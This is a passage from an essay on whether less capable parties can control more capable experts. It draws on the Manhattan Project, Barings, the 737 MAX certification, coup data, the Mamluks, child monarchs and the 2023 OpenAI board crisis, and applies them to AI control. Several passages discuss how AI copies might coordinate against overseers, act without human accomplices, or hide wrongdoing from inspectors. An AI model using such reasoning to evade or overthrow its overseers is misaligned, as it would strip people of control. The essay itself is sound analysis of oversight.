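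In 1945 some of the scientists tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June a committee in Chicago under the Nobel laureate James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would lead to an arms race, and proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. The War Department asked a panel of four physicists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, about a demonstration. They could think of none that was likely to end the war, and added that they had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems. In July Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on publicly stated terms. The petition went through army channels, where Groves held it until 1 August, and Truman apparently never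 saw it.

Groves did not need to understand Szilard's physics to delay his petition. The scientists had also lost most of their bargaining power by 1945. The army had the bombs, the aircraft and a chain of command that led to the President, and Szilard, who could have refused to work on a chain reaction in 1942, could no longer take back what he had contributed.

The withdrawal of Oppenheimer's security clearance required even less technical knowledge. After the war he led the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the weapons programme, and in 1949 he opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The government suspended his clearance in December 1953. A three-man board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring it, and on 29 June 1954 the commission agreed by four votes to one, which ended his access to the government's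 secrets. The dissenters were the only scientist on the board, the chemist Ward Evans, and the only physicist on the commission, Henry Smyth. Both were outvoted by people who, unlike them, could not have followed Oppenheimer's work.

The US government could do without J. Robert Oppenheimer when it revoked his security clearance in 1954 because other physicists, including Edward Teller, who testified against him, carried on building weapons. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been flawed. But the revocation had still worked as a means of control. The government was far more capable than its experts in the broad sense, although it was far less capable in physics.

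Groves's system let the army overrule scientists who disagreed openly, but it failed against a physicist who hid what he was doing. Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, gave its design to the Soviet Union in 1945. Dividing information did little to stop him because he needed to know the design to do his job. Army security did not catch him. Codebreakers reading old Soviet messages led investigators to him in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950.

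### Barings Bank

Nick Leeson also hid what he was doing, but his employers could have found out without breaking any codes. Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. He was authorised to profit from small price differences between the exchanges in Singapore and Osaka. He was supposed to buy on one exchange what he sold on the other, so that gains and losses would cancel out, leaving the bank with little risk. He also made large bets on Japanese shares and bonds, and hid the losses in secret accounts.

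The official British inquiry published its findings in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). According to the summary in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the hidden losses exceeded £200 million at the end of 1994 and reached £827 million by 27 February 1995. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The group, which had about £350 million in capital, collapsed.

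Leeson, Barings' trader in Singapore, knew how large his bets were, but his managers in London did not. The inquiry did not blame the complexity of the business. Apart from Leeson, Barings consisted mostly of experienced bankers, with auditors to help them, and they did not have to be better traders than he was to notice that something was wrong. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, described several warning signs to Parliament (Hansard, 1995). Barings was apparently lending clients more than £300 million to trade in Singapore, although they had put up only about £31 million in collateral. Nobody in London tried to match Leeson's requests for money to any known trading position, and anyone who had examined the figures he sent in support should have seen that they were meaningless. The London office also had some information about the account he was using to hide his losses, but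 nobody analysed it.

A separate inquiry in Singapore, by Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, found that the bank had received more evidence. When a trader's position loses money, the exchange demands a larger deposit, and this demand is known as a margin call. Baring Securities, another part of the group, received details every day of the margin calls on all Barings' Singapore trades, according to the trade press article *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

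Leeson was both Barings' chief trader and the head of the office that processed the trades, so he could alter the records of his own trades. In August 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended taking the second job away from him, but management did not.

One reason was that Leeson reported to several superiors. Clarke said that no one at Barings had accepted responsibility for his activities for the whole of 1994. Aghion and Tirole list multiple superiors, along with overwork and urgent decisions, among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. Another reason was that he seemed to be making a lot of money. Managers acknowledged at one point that his supposedly safe trades produced more than 60 per cent of the bank's worldwide derivatives revenue. The draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after the bank had set aside the same amount for bonuses. The Singapore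 inquiry accused former top executives of deliberately covering up warning signs, according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*.

The managers did need some knowledge that they lacked. The Reserve Bank of Australia noted that Leeson's authorised business, which involved very large positions in two countries and dealings with four subsidiaries, helped hide his unauthorised trading. Senior managers in London did not seem to understand how much the exchanges would normally require as deposits. An English judge, Jonathan Parker, later held that directors may delegate work but must keep supervising it and know enough about the business to do so. He disqualified three of the bank's directors from running companies for between four and six years, as the University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties* recounts.

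Barings and the Bank of England each had a way to limit Barings' exposure to Leeson's trading that required some arithmetic and a willingness to say no, but no talent for trading Japanese futures. Leeson needed money from London to keep his positions open. If his managers had refused to send more at the end of 1994 and closed his positions, the loss might have been small enough for Barings to survive. Instead, they let the funding grow to twice the group's capital. The Bank of England normally required banks to tell it in advance about any exposure above a quarter of their capital, but it informally relaxed this rule for Barings in 1993 and took almost two years to reimpose the limit. The inquiry could not determine whether the delay contributed to the collapse.

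Closer checking is also less risky for a bank in this position than for the minister in the example, who may discourage her officials from looking for good projects if she keeps overruling them. Everyone at Barings knew in advance that secret bets were forbidden, and Aghion and Tirole point out that in such cases more monitoring simply makes people behave better. But the checking has to be quick. Leeson's losses roughly quadrupled in the first eight weeks of 1995, and a quarter of the bank's total loss came on a single day, so an annual audit might have been too late.

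### The Boeing 737 MAX

Checking an airliner is harder than checking whether a loan has collateral, and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), used the manufacturer's own engineers to do much of it. The FAA must certify an aircraft type before it can carry passengers. Some Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, act for the FAA in checking that the company's designs comply with the agency's rules. These engineers are formally part of the regulator's capability, although they work for the firm it regulates. This arrangement builds in the same double counting that makes the comparison between a state and its physicists unfair.

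The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier versions, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the aircraft met the air. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

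Boeing did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The rules allowed Boeing to withhold the test result, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

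In 2013 an authorised representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older function, which would avoid closer scrutiny by the FAA and extra training for pilots. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings, both of which later contributed to the crashes. He did not take these concerns to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

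Without Boeing's employees, the FAA had to rely on its own engineers. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the agency had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Yet both the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The inspector general also found that the arrangement did not give Boeing's representatives enough independence. One party's staff wrote the committee's report, but the inspector general's findings support it on these points.

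More expertise at the FAA would not have been enough, because the agency was evidently unwilling to use all the knowledge it had. Several of its officials documented cases, involving various Boeing designs, in which the agency's specialists judged something unsafe and its managers sided with the company. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff from early 2020, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49 per cent thought nobody would address safety concerns.

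The FAA could have used its right to refuse in the way that Aghion and Tirole suggest, by withholding the certificate until Boeing showed how long pilots took to recover from a false activation of MCAS. Boeing could have shown this with a simulator test, which another pilot could repeat. But the FAA would have had to know to ask for this evidence, and Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical. A principal who demands proof that a proposal won't cause a particular kind of harm must first have thought of that harm. The committee wanted the law to require companies to disclose such test results, so that the regulator would not have to guess what to ask for.

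The FAA's other power was to ground the aircraft after it had entered service. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation, in which the agent can act without prior approval and the principal can intervene later, at a high cost. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash, and after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. The order worked, and the aircraft was still grounded 18 months later. But the FAA acted only after two new aircraft of the same model had crashed in similar circumstances within five months, which was evidence that anybody could understand without special knowledge of software.

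The inspector general's office made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. Two were still open in June 2026, including one to update the rules on adding new technology to existing aircraft models.

### How much of an institution faces the expert

Barings and the US government were far more capable overall than the people they failed to control, but that mattered less than how much of their capability they directed at those people. A bank's thousand accountants don't protect it from the man who runs its Singapore account if none of them looks at that account.

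Detecting a fault is also only one step in correcting it. Suppose an institution examines half of an expert's work, recognises 80 per cent of the faults in what it examines, and acts on a quarter of those it recognises. It corrects 10 per cent of the expert's faults (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25). Hiring inspectors who recognise every fault in the work they examine would raise this only to 12.5 per cent, while acting on everything the old inspectors find would raise it to 40 per cent. The auditors at Barings had found the dangerous flaw in Leeson's position six months before the collapse, so cleverer auditors would have made little difference. At the FAA, both recognition and action were weak.

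Control can therefore survive a large gap in knowledge if the less knowledgeable party can withhold something the expert needs, such as money, a certificate or access to secrets. The people who excluded Oppenheimer did this, and Leeson's managers could have done it. The cases favour LeCun because the rest of an institution could stop experts who knew much more than it did. They also support his opponents, because the money, certificates and secrets belonged to institutions rather than to individual leaders.

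Refusal is a crude form of control, however, because it lets a party stop an expert but not get good work out of him. A regulator who cannot tell safe aircraft from dangerous ones could refuse to certify any, but that would prevent air travel as well as crashes. Refusal also works only if inaction is safe and the expert has not already done the damage. Once Fuchs had passed information to the Soviet Union, for example, Groves could not take it back.

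Dismissal, too, is cheap only while the other experts stay at work, as nearly all the weapons physicists did after Oppenheimer's exclusion.

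## What happens when the controlled experts act together

If the other weapons physicists had quit when Oppenheimer's security clearance was revoked, the government would have had to choose between that decision and its weapons programme. Physicists who stop work deprive a state of their knowledge. Soldiers and police can do more, because a state's coercive power depends largely on their willingness to use it. When they organise, they pool information, personnel and force as a state does, so comparing one expert with a whole state is no longer enough.

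### Hume on opinion

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, wondered how a few people so easily govern a great many. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of despots. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he used slave soldiers, the mamluks, to keep those subjects in order, and he had to lead the mamluks "like men, by their opinion".

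Hume meant two kinds of opinion. People may believe that a government is useful to them and at least as good as any other they could easily get. They may also believe that the rulers have a right to power, often only because the rulers have held it for a long time, or that the existing distribution of property is rightful. Hume wrote that a government is very secure if the belief in its usefulness prevails among "those who have the force in their hands".

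Hume considered fear less basic than opinion. A tyrant can hurt only a few people with his own hands, and the rest of his power depends on each person's own opinion of him or on the "presumed opinion of others". A guard who hates the tyrant obeys because he presumes that the other guards would arrest him if he refused. They may hate the tyrant too, and obey for the same reason.

This weakens the claim that the minister's state is more capable than her experts in the broad sense, which includes force. That claim counts the army and the police on the state's side. When the state tries to control the army, its side is reduced to politicians and civil servants with a legal right to give orders, and perhaps some police.

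### Why each guard obeys

Suppose a king has a hundred guards, and a revolt succeeds if sixty of them join it. A guard who joins a successful revolt gains 10, and one who joins a failed revolt loses 40. A guard who stays loyal loses nothing if the revolt fails, but loses 15 if it succeeds, because the new rulers dismiss him. If he thinks it will succeed with probability *p*, he does better to join when

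10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) > −15*p*, which means *p* > 40/65, or about 62 per cent.

All hundred guards might prefer another king and still obey this one for years, because each thinks a rebellion has less than a 62 per cent chance of success. If each thought the chance was higher, they would all rebel. In both cases their expectations come true. A change in what the guards expect of each other can therefore bring down the king, even if what they want and how well they fight stay the same.

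Guards may also differ in how many others must rebel before they join, a situation the sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed in 1978. In a garrison of a hundred, one guard might rebel alone, another once one man has, another once two have, and so on up to a guard who waits for the other ninety-nine. The first man's revolt then leads all the others to join. But if the second man had waited for two others instead of one, the revolt would have ended with the first. Nobody could tell from the guards' complaints which of these two almost identical garrisons was about to overthrow the king.

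The same difficulty in coordinating protects any employer who is weaker than the experts combined, although copies of one AI system might coordinate more easily than people do.

Recent events in two African countries show how much the success of a revolt depends on whether others join it. In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began in September 2025. According to UNDP's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026), part of one army unit, which handled personnel and administrative and technical services, sided with the protesters on 11 October. The president's authority collapsed and he left the country. Three days later the unit announced it was taking control of the armed forces and the state, and on 17 October a colonel took office as interim president.

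In Benin that December, rebels from the special forces seized the national television station (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes 2026) and announced on air that they had removed the president (UNDP). Such an announcement can work by making soldiers elsewhere think the outcome is settled. This one failed, and the government regained full control a day later. The special forces' training didn't make up for other soldiers' failure to join them.

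### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting chief executive. The data therefore cover people whom the ruler was supposed to control, and exclude foreign invasions, popular uprisings and plots that were never carried out. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 attempt by Soviet officials, who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure.

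Powell and Thyne combined 14 earlier datasets and checked the doubtful cases against news reports and historical accounts. They found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, and 227 succeeded. The political scientist Jonathan Powell still updates the data. On 29 August 2026 he added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) gives a total of more than 490 since 1950.

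Other counts give somewhat higher success rates. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a dataset at the University of Illinois, goes back to 1945. Salah Ben Hammou and Powell counted the coups in Africa since 2020 in a December 2025 article on allAfrica.

| Data | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| The same dataset, extended to 2023 | 491 | 245 | 49.9% |
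| Cline Center, 1945 to early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |
| allAfrica, Africa from 2020 to December 2025 | 16 | 11 | 68.8% |

The Cline Center also lists 281 conspiracies that never became overt attempts. If these are counted as failures, the success rate in its data falls to 41 per cent.

The success rate of about one half covers only officers who attempted a coup, so it does not apply to officers in general. Plotters who fail may go to prison or die, so they usually wait until they expect to win, and those who never see a good chance never enter the data. The 491 attempts occurred over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or roughly one attempt in every 25 country-years and one success in every 50.

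Nearly every army could defeat the civilians who command it, yet in most years most armies leave their governments in place. This supports LeCun's view that people with superior abilities often take orders. But a government can also avoid a coup by giving officers the budget, promotions or policies they want, so we can't tell from data on coups whether a government controls its army or is afraid of it.

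Civilians who try to seize power without the army's support do badly. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

### Rulers who divide their forces

Many rulers try to keep soldiers from acting together by creating a second armed force, such as a presidential guard or a militia, outside the army's chain of command. Political scientists call this *counterbalancing*. It could work by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, since commanders of separate forces rarely meet, or by giving some soldiers a reason to fight the plotters.

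In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), the political scientist Erica De Bruin tested both ideas with 16 case studies and data on security forces in many countries. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had divided their forces, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist the coup.

In the example of the guards, suppose the new rulers would disband the separate force, so that its members would lose 15 after a successful coup whether or not they had joined the coup. Compared with staying loyal, a member who joins then gains nothing if the coup succeeds and loses 40 if it fails. He never does better by joining, however likely he thinks success is. Ordinary guards stay loyal only while they expect the others to, but his reason for staying loyal doesn't depend on what he expects the others to do.

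Divided forces did not make coup attempts rarer, though, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, explains that a rival force can anger the regular army. De Bruin acknowledges that rulers may instead create new forces because they already expect a coup. New militias and intelligence services were followed by more attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police forces had no clear effect. Armed counterweights also made coup attempts more likely to grow into civil wars. In the Dominican Republic, for example, the 1963 coup was bloodless, but the 1965 coup led to civil war.

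De Bruin also found that a country's military strength correlates only weakly with the success of coups there. So anyone who measures each side's resources before a coup, as a defender of the broad sense of capability might, has to know whom the soldiers will obey as well as how many there are.

A guard strong enough to stop the army can also remove the ruler it protects. In 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, commander of Niger's presidential guard, overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum and took his place, saying Bazoum had failed to bring security. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) recounts that security then worsened and that junior officers and frontline soldiers suffered much of the harm. In 2025 soldiers at one garrison mutinied over living conditions and shortages, and detained the senior officers who had flown in to negotiate.

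On 29 August 2026 soldiers attacked key sites in the capital, including the presidential palace. This time the presidential guard drove them back. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) cites a diplomatic source who said that the guard retook an air base with Russian help. Tchiani survived because his forces were divided and because foreign forces helped him.

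### The Mamluks take Egypt

Hume did not mention the history behind his example of the sultan and his mamluks. Al-Salih Ayyub, of the Ayyubid dynasty founded by Saladin, became sultan of Egypt in 1240. Relatives and free soldiers had deserted him during his struggle for power, so he bought large numbers of young slaves, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea. They converted to Islam, trained for years as mounted archers and were then freed. His best regiment, the Bahriyya, had roughly a thousand men and lived in barracks on an island in the Nile.

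Al-Salih controlled his mamluks through a carefully designed system. The young men had no property and no relatives in Egypt, and they owed their careers to one master. Weber thought that rulers gained power by recruiting such people. The system worked for al-Salih, whose mamluks served him until he died.

Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died in November 1249, as a crusading army under Louis IX of France advanced on Cairo. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, kept his death secret while his son Turanshah travelled from Mesopotamia to succeed him. In February 1250 the crusaders surprised the Egyptian camp near Mansura and killed the army's commander. The Bahriyya counterattacked and destroyed the crusaders' vanguard, and in April the Egyptians captured Louis.

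Turanshah arrived after the battle at Mansura and gave important posts to companions he had brought with him. According to chroniclers, he slashed the tops off candles when drunk and said he would do the same to the Bahriyya. On 2 May 1250 a group of the Bahriyya killed him. The chroniclers add that he called for help but nobody in the surrounding army came.

Turanshah had inherited his father's office, treasury and army, but not the loyalty of the men who made the army effective. They could see that they would lose their positions if he stayed in power, they lived and fought together, and they had just learned how much the state depended on them. This made it much easier for them to act together than it is for most subjects. Turanshah's other troops could have protected him, but apparently none of them wanted to be the first to try.

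The Mamluks still needed other people to accept their rule. They first made Shajar al-Durr sultan. In the summer one of their own, Aybak, took the title, and the officers soon gave him a small Ayyubid boy as nominal co-ruler to satisfy people who thought only the old dynasty had a right to rule. Tax collectors and judges went on working for the new masters, as Weber would have predicted.

The Mamluks took power together but did not stay united. Aybak had the leader of the Bahriyya killed in 1254, and Shajar al-Durr, by then his wife, had Aybak murdered in 1257. In 1260 the officer Baybars murdered the sultan Qutuz, a few weeks after both had helped defeat the Mongols. But these quarrels did not bring the Ayyubids back to power in Egypt. Mamluk sultans ruled until the Ottomans conquered the country in 1517, and they kept control by buying and training new slaves, who were often just as dangerous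 to them.

Egypt may not have been exceptional. In 2013 the political scientist Lisa Blaydes and the economist Eric Chaney compared how long rulers reigned in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns in the two regions were about equally long in the eighth century, but Christian kings later reigned much longer than Muslim sultans. Blaydes and Chaney connect this difference with how the rulers raised armies. Kings relied on landholding nobles who could bargain with them, while sultans relied on imported slave soldiers.

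The Mamluks were experts in war, and nothing suggests that they reasoned better than Turanshah about anything else. The case therefore shows what trained people can do when they are armed and united, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a gap in intelligence.

### Child monarchs

Child monarchs are better evidence on that point, because their ministers clearly know more and reason better than they do. Hanson used an imaginary young monarch to suggest that more capable ministers need not be a danger, and Armstrong replied with examples of real young monarchs.

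In 1483 the twelve-year-old Edward V of England lost his throne to his uncle and protector, who became Richard III and probably had him killed. Athittayawong, a king of Ayutthaya (in what is now Thailand), was about ten when his chief minister deposed him in 1629, after a reign of little more than a month. Armstrong's third example, the Guangxu Emperor of China, fits less well because he came to the throne at four but was twenty-seven when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest in 1898.

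A commenter replied that a list of deposed child rulers proves little, because advisers and generals have deposed many adult rulers too. The relevant test is whether children were deposed at a higher rate than adults. Ministers are presumably about as able under a child as under an adult, so the comparison would isolate the effect of a wider gap in ability between ruler and minister. If the rates were the same, the gap would seem not to matter.

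Nobody appears to have measured this directly. The closest evidence comes from *Delivering Stability* (2014), a study by the political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell of 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared rules of succession rather than rulers' ages, and found that monarchs were less likely to lose their thrones in states where the eldest son inherited.

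This is indirect evidence in Hanson's favour. When the eldest son inherits, the crown sometimes passes to a small child, whereas election by the nobles or succession by the late king's brother usually produces an adult. If a ruler's lack of ability were the main danger, inheritance by the eldest son should have led to more depositions. Kokkonen and Sundell argue that it gave the nobility a known successor to rally around, who was usually young enough to wait his turn. In Hume's terms, everybody could presume whom the others would support. But child kings may still have faced a higher risk, hidden in the overall figures because the rule protected adult kings so well.

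England alone has too few cases to show whether child rulers are deposed more often than older ones. Between 1066 and 1603, six English kings came to the throne before they were sixteen. They reigned for a total of about 36 years before reaching that age, and only Edward V lost his crown during that time. Rulers aged sixteen or over lost theirs by force six times in about 500 years, leaving out doubtful cases such as Lady Jane Grey. That is one deposition per 83 years of rule by older monarchs and one per 36 years of rule by children, though the rate for children is based on Edward V's deposition alone.

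Four of the other five reached adulthood as kings, and Edward VI died of an illness at fifteen. Edward III, one of the four, became king at fourteen, while his mother and her ally Roger Mortimer governed in his name. In 1330, when he was seventeen, he and a small group of friends seized Mortimer at Nottingham Castle, and Mortimer was hanged a few weeks later. Mortimer had more experience and, until then, more power. But everyone else accepted Edward as king, so men who wanted to remove Mortimer knew whom to join.

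### The OpenAI board

A company's staff can overrule the people in charge without force, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. At the time, a non-profit controlled OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the non-profit's board had full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors did so, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

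By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board.

| Party | What it held | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The legal right to dismiss and appoint the chief executive | Anyone who could do the work if the staff left |
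| Staff | The skill and labour needed to develop the models | Any vote on the board |
| Investors, chiefly Microsoft | Money, computing power and jobs for people who left | Any vote on the board |

Without OpenAI's staff, the board would still have had the company's models, code and name, but few people able to improve or even run the models. It also depended for its computers on Microsoft, which had committed about 13 billion dollars to OpenAI and had rights to use much of its technology. The board would therefore have been much weaker than the staff in both knowledge and resources.

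The letter also solved the staff's coordination problem. An engineer who resigned alone would have lost his job and changed nothing, but each new signature made signing safer and the threat more credible. Microsoft reduced the risk further by hiring Altman and Brockman and offering jobs to everyone else. The employees also had a financial reason to act, because a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion was in doubt.

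The board was divided. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the decision. Another director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission to ensure that AI benefits humanity. If the whole board had believed this, it could have held out, because the staff's threat worked only on people who wanted OpenAI to survive.

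The staff did not win everything. Altman had to accept an outside investigation and did not return to the board until March 2024. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, remained a director. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated, concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

OpenAI's staff already knew more about building AI than the board did before the dismissal. The difference afterwards was that nearly all of them were making the same demand, and a rich company had promised to employ them. The weapons physicists of 1954 could not have expected a similar offer, because no lawful employer except the government wanted nuclear weapons.

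## Whether people control institutions more capable than themselves

The objection to LeCun's example depends on the claim that a state or a large firm is more capable than any person in it. But in theory, voters control states and shareholders control firms. If they do so in practice, less capable parties control more capable ones, and defending Hinton's remark against the example of the minister and her advisers has led to a larger counterexample.

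Whether voters are less capable than the state also depends on whether they are compared with it individually or together. One voter among tens of millions is far less capable than the state, but she doesn't control it. All the voters together may control it, but they include its soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, without whom it could do almost nothing. If capability includes resources and force, the electorate is therefore more capable than the state, and its control would be unsurprising. If only knowledge and reasoning count, the electorate is a better example of a less capable group controlling a more capable institution. A health ministry pools the judgement of thousands of specialists, while voters mostly pool a choice between a few parties every few years, and many of them know little about health policy.

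### Corporations in place of AI

Grace uses corporations to test the whole argument that advanced AI will lead to catastrophe. In outline, the argument has three steps.

1. Any superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it acts so as to bring about particular outcomes.
2. Those outcomes would probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
3. Such systems would be capable enough to take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

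Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals because investors pay them to. A goal such as maximising revenue leaves out most of what people care about, and nobody knows how to give a company a goal that includes all of it. Corporations can also do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should be about to take control of the future from humanity. Grace thinks the argument identifies real problems with corporations, but few people expect those problems to kill everyone. Because the argument leads to a false conclusion about corporations, it needs repair before anyone relies on it for AI.

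Grace suggests ways to repair the argument about AI. Corporations may be safe because they consist of people, who can rein them in, or because they are not smart or coherent enough to take over. If so, Grace says, the argument has to state these conditions. It would then apply only to systems that do not consist of people, are much more capable than a corporation and pursue their goals consistently. People can investigate each of these conditions separately.

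AI most clearly meets the condition about people. To poison a city's water, a company would need managers, engineers and drivers. Many of them would refuse, and any of them could call the police. An AI system does not need human accomplices for work it can do itself, and a company staffed by AI would also lack this safeguard.

The condition about coherence is harder to assess. A company's sales department may promise what its engineers cannot build, so the company works against itself. An AI that notices such conflicts in its own goals may still fail to remove them. In Grace's example, a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears. Its preferences still run in a circle, so it is no more coherent than before. Grace suspects that most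 corrections would do better than this one, but does not know how coherent they would make the system.

### Efficiency

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that corporations fall far short of superintelligence. His standard is *efficiency*, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines relative to an observer. A party's beliefs are efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. It may misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you cannot know that its estimate is 10 per cent too high. Its choices are efficient relative to you if you can never think of a strategy that serves its goals better than the one it picks.

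The prices of heavily traded shares come close to the standard for beliefs. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move over the next month. A good chess program meets the standard for choices relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks like a blunder to her, she should conclude she has missed something.

Nobody treats companies as efficient in this sense. Outsiders often recognise a company's mistakes years before it corrects them, and economic theory does not rule this out. If companies were efficient, a government could get the best nuclear power plant any human could imagine just by writing a good enough contract. According to Arbital, most companies do not even run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on the results of decisions, to help choose between plans.

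A commenter on the article argues that a system could be hard to control before it is efficient, if it surpasses people in some ways but not others. The inefficiency of corporations therefore does not prove that they are a poor comparison for AI. The commenter also thinks that people reason better about AI by imagining an idealised corporation than an idealised human. The reply is that efficiency still separates the most important superintelligences from much weaker things that people are tempted to treat as equally dangerous.

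Both points seem right, because efficiency affects some means of control more than others. If an efficient company dumped waste in a river, the waste would still be there, and the state could fine the company for it. But if the company gained by hiding the waste, no inspector could expect to think of a hiding place that it had overlooked. Real companies are much easier to catch, because many employees know their secrets and any of them may talk. Real companies also get through a lot of work, but they take so long over each decision that a legislature can sometimes act in time.

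### Bowkis's answer

Bowkis cites people's control over states and corporations as evidence against Hinton, but Bowkis's account of that control partly helps Hinton's defenders. According to Bowkis, this control has worked only when a few people persuaded a similarly powerful institution to reward or punish the dangerous one. For example, states impose sanctions on other states, and the European Union passes laws to stop social media companies from spreading misinformation. Even these measures have not always succeeded.

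This means the objection largely holds for companies. A woman who lives beside a chemical plant cannot stop it from polluting, but the state can, and the state has more money and force than the company. The company may still know more about its chemicals than the state does, so the objection is weaker if only knowledge and reasoning count as capability.

The answer works less well for states. A foreign power can deter a government from starting a war but can seldom set its health policy, so most of the control has to come from courts, parliaments, parties and newspapers inside the country. People have to direct each of these institutions, and no person is as capable as the institution they direct. A European law against a social media company, for example, begins with a few officials and politicians. If they answer only to another institution, people have to direct that institution too.

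This chain may end with people, such as voters or a party's leaders, who control an institution more capable than themselves, which would be a counterexample to Hinton. Or it may have no end, because the institutions restrain each other in a circle and no person controls them all. In that case the objection still holds, but people are safe only as long as the institutions remain rivals and their rivalry happens to serve people's interests.

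Bowkis hopes that people can use rivalry to control AI as well. In a method called debate, two AI models of similar ability argue before a human judge. The method assumes that exposing an opponent's lie is easier than misleading the judge. Bowkis admits that the judge may be unable to follow a debate between very capable models. Grace argues that incentives keep even most malicious people from doing much harm, because serious wrongdoing usually doesn't benefit them, but that incentives probably restrain a narrower range of motives in more capable creatures.

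### Owners and managers

Shareholders' control over companies may be weaker than the law suggests. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that shareholders had lost control of America's largest companies to managers. Means had published an early version of the evidence in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). He defined control as the actual power to choose a company's board of directors and asked who had that power in the 200 largest railways, utilities and industrial companies.

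Means found that managers controlled 44 per cent of these companies, which held 58 per cent of the group's wealth. Owners of at least half the stock controlled only 11 per cent of the companies, with 6 per cent of the wealth. In most of the others, someone with a minority of the stock had control, often through a legal device such as a chain of holding companies. Means had reasonably reliable information for only about two-thirds of the companies and called many of his classifications "careful guesses".

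Means explained how managers could keep control of a company while owning almost none of its stock. At the end of 1929, the largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34 per cent of its stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent. A small shareholder could ignore the annual election, attend and cast a vote that made no difference, or sign a form that let a committee vote for her. The managers appointed the committee, so in practice they chose their own successors. The closest parallel he could find was the Catholic Church, in which the pope chooses the cardinals who elect the next pope.

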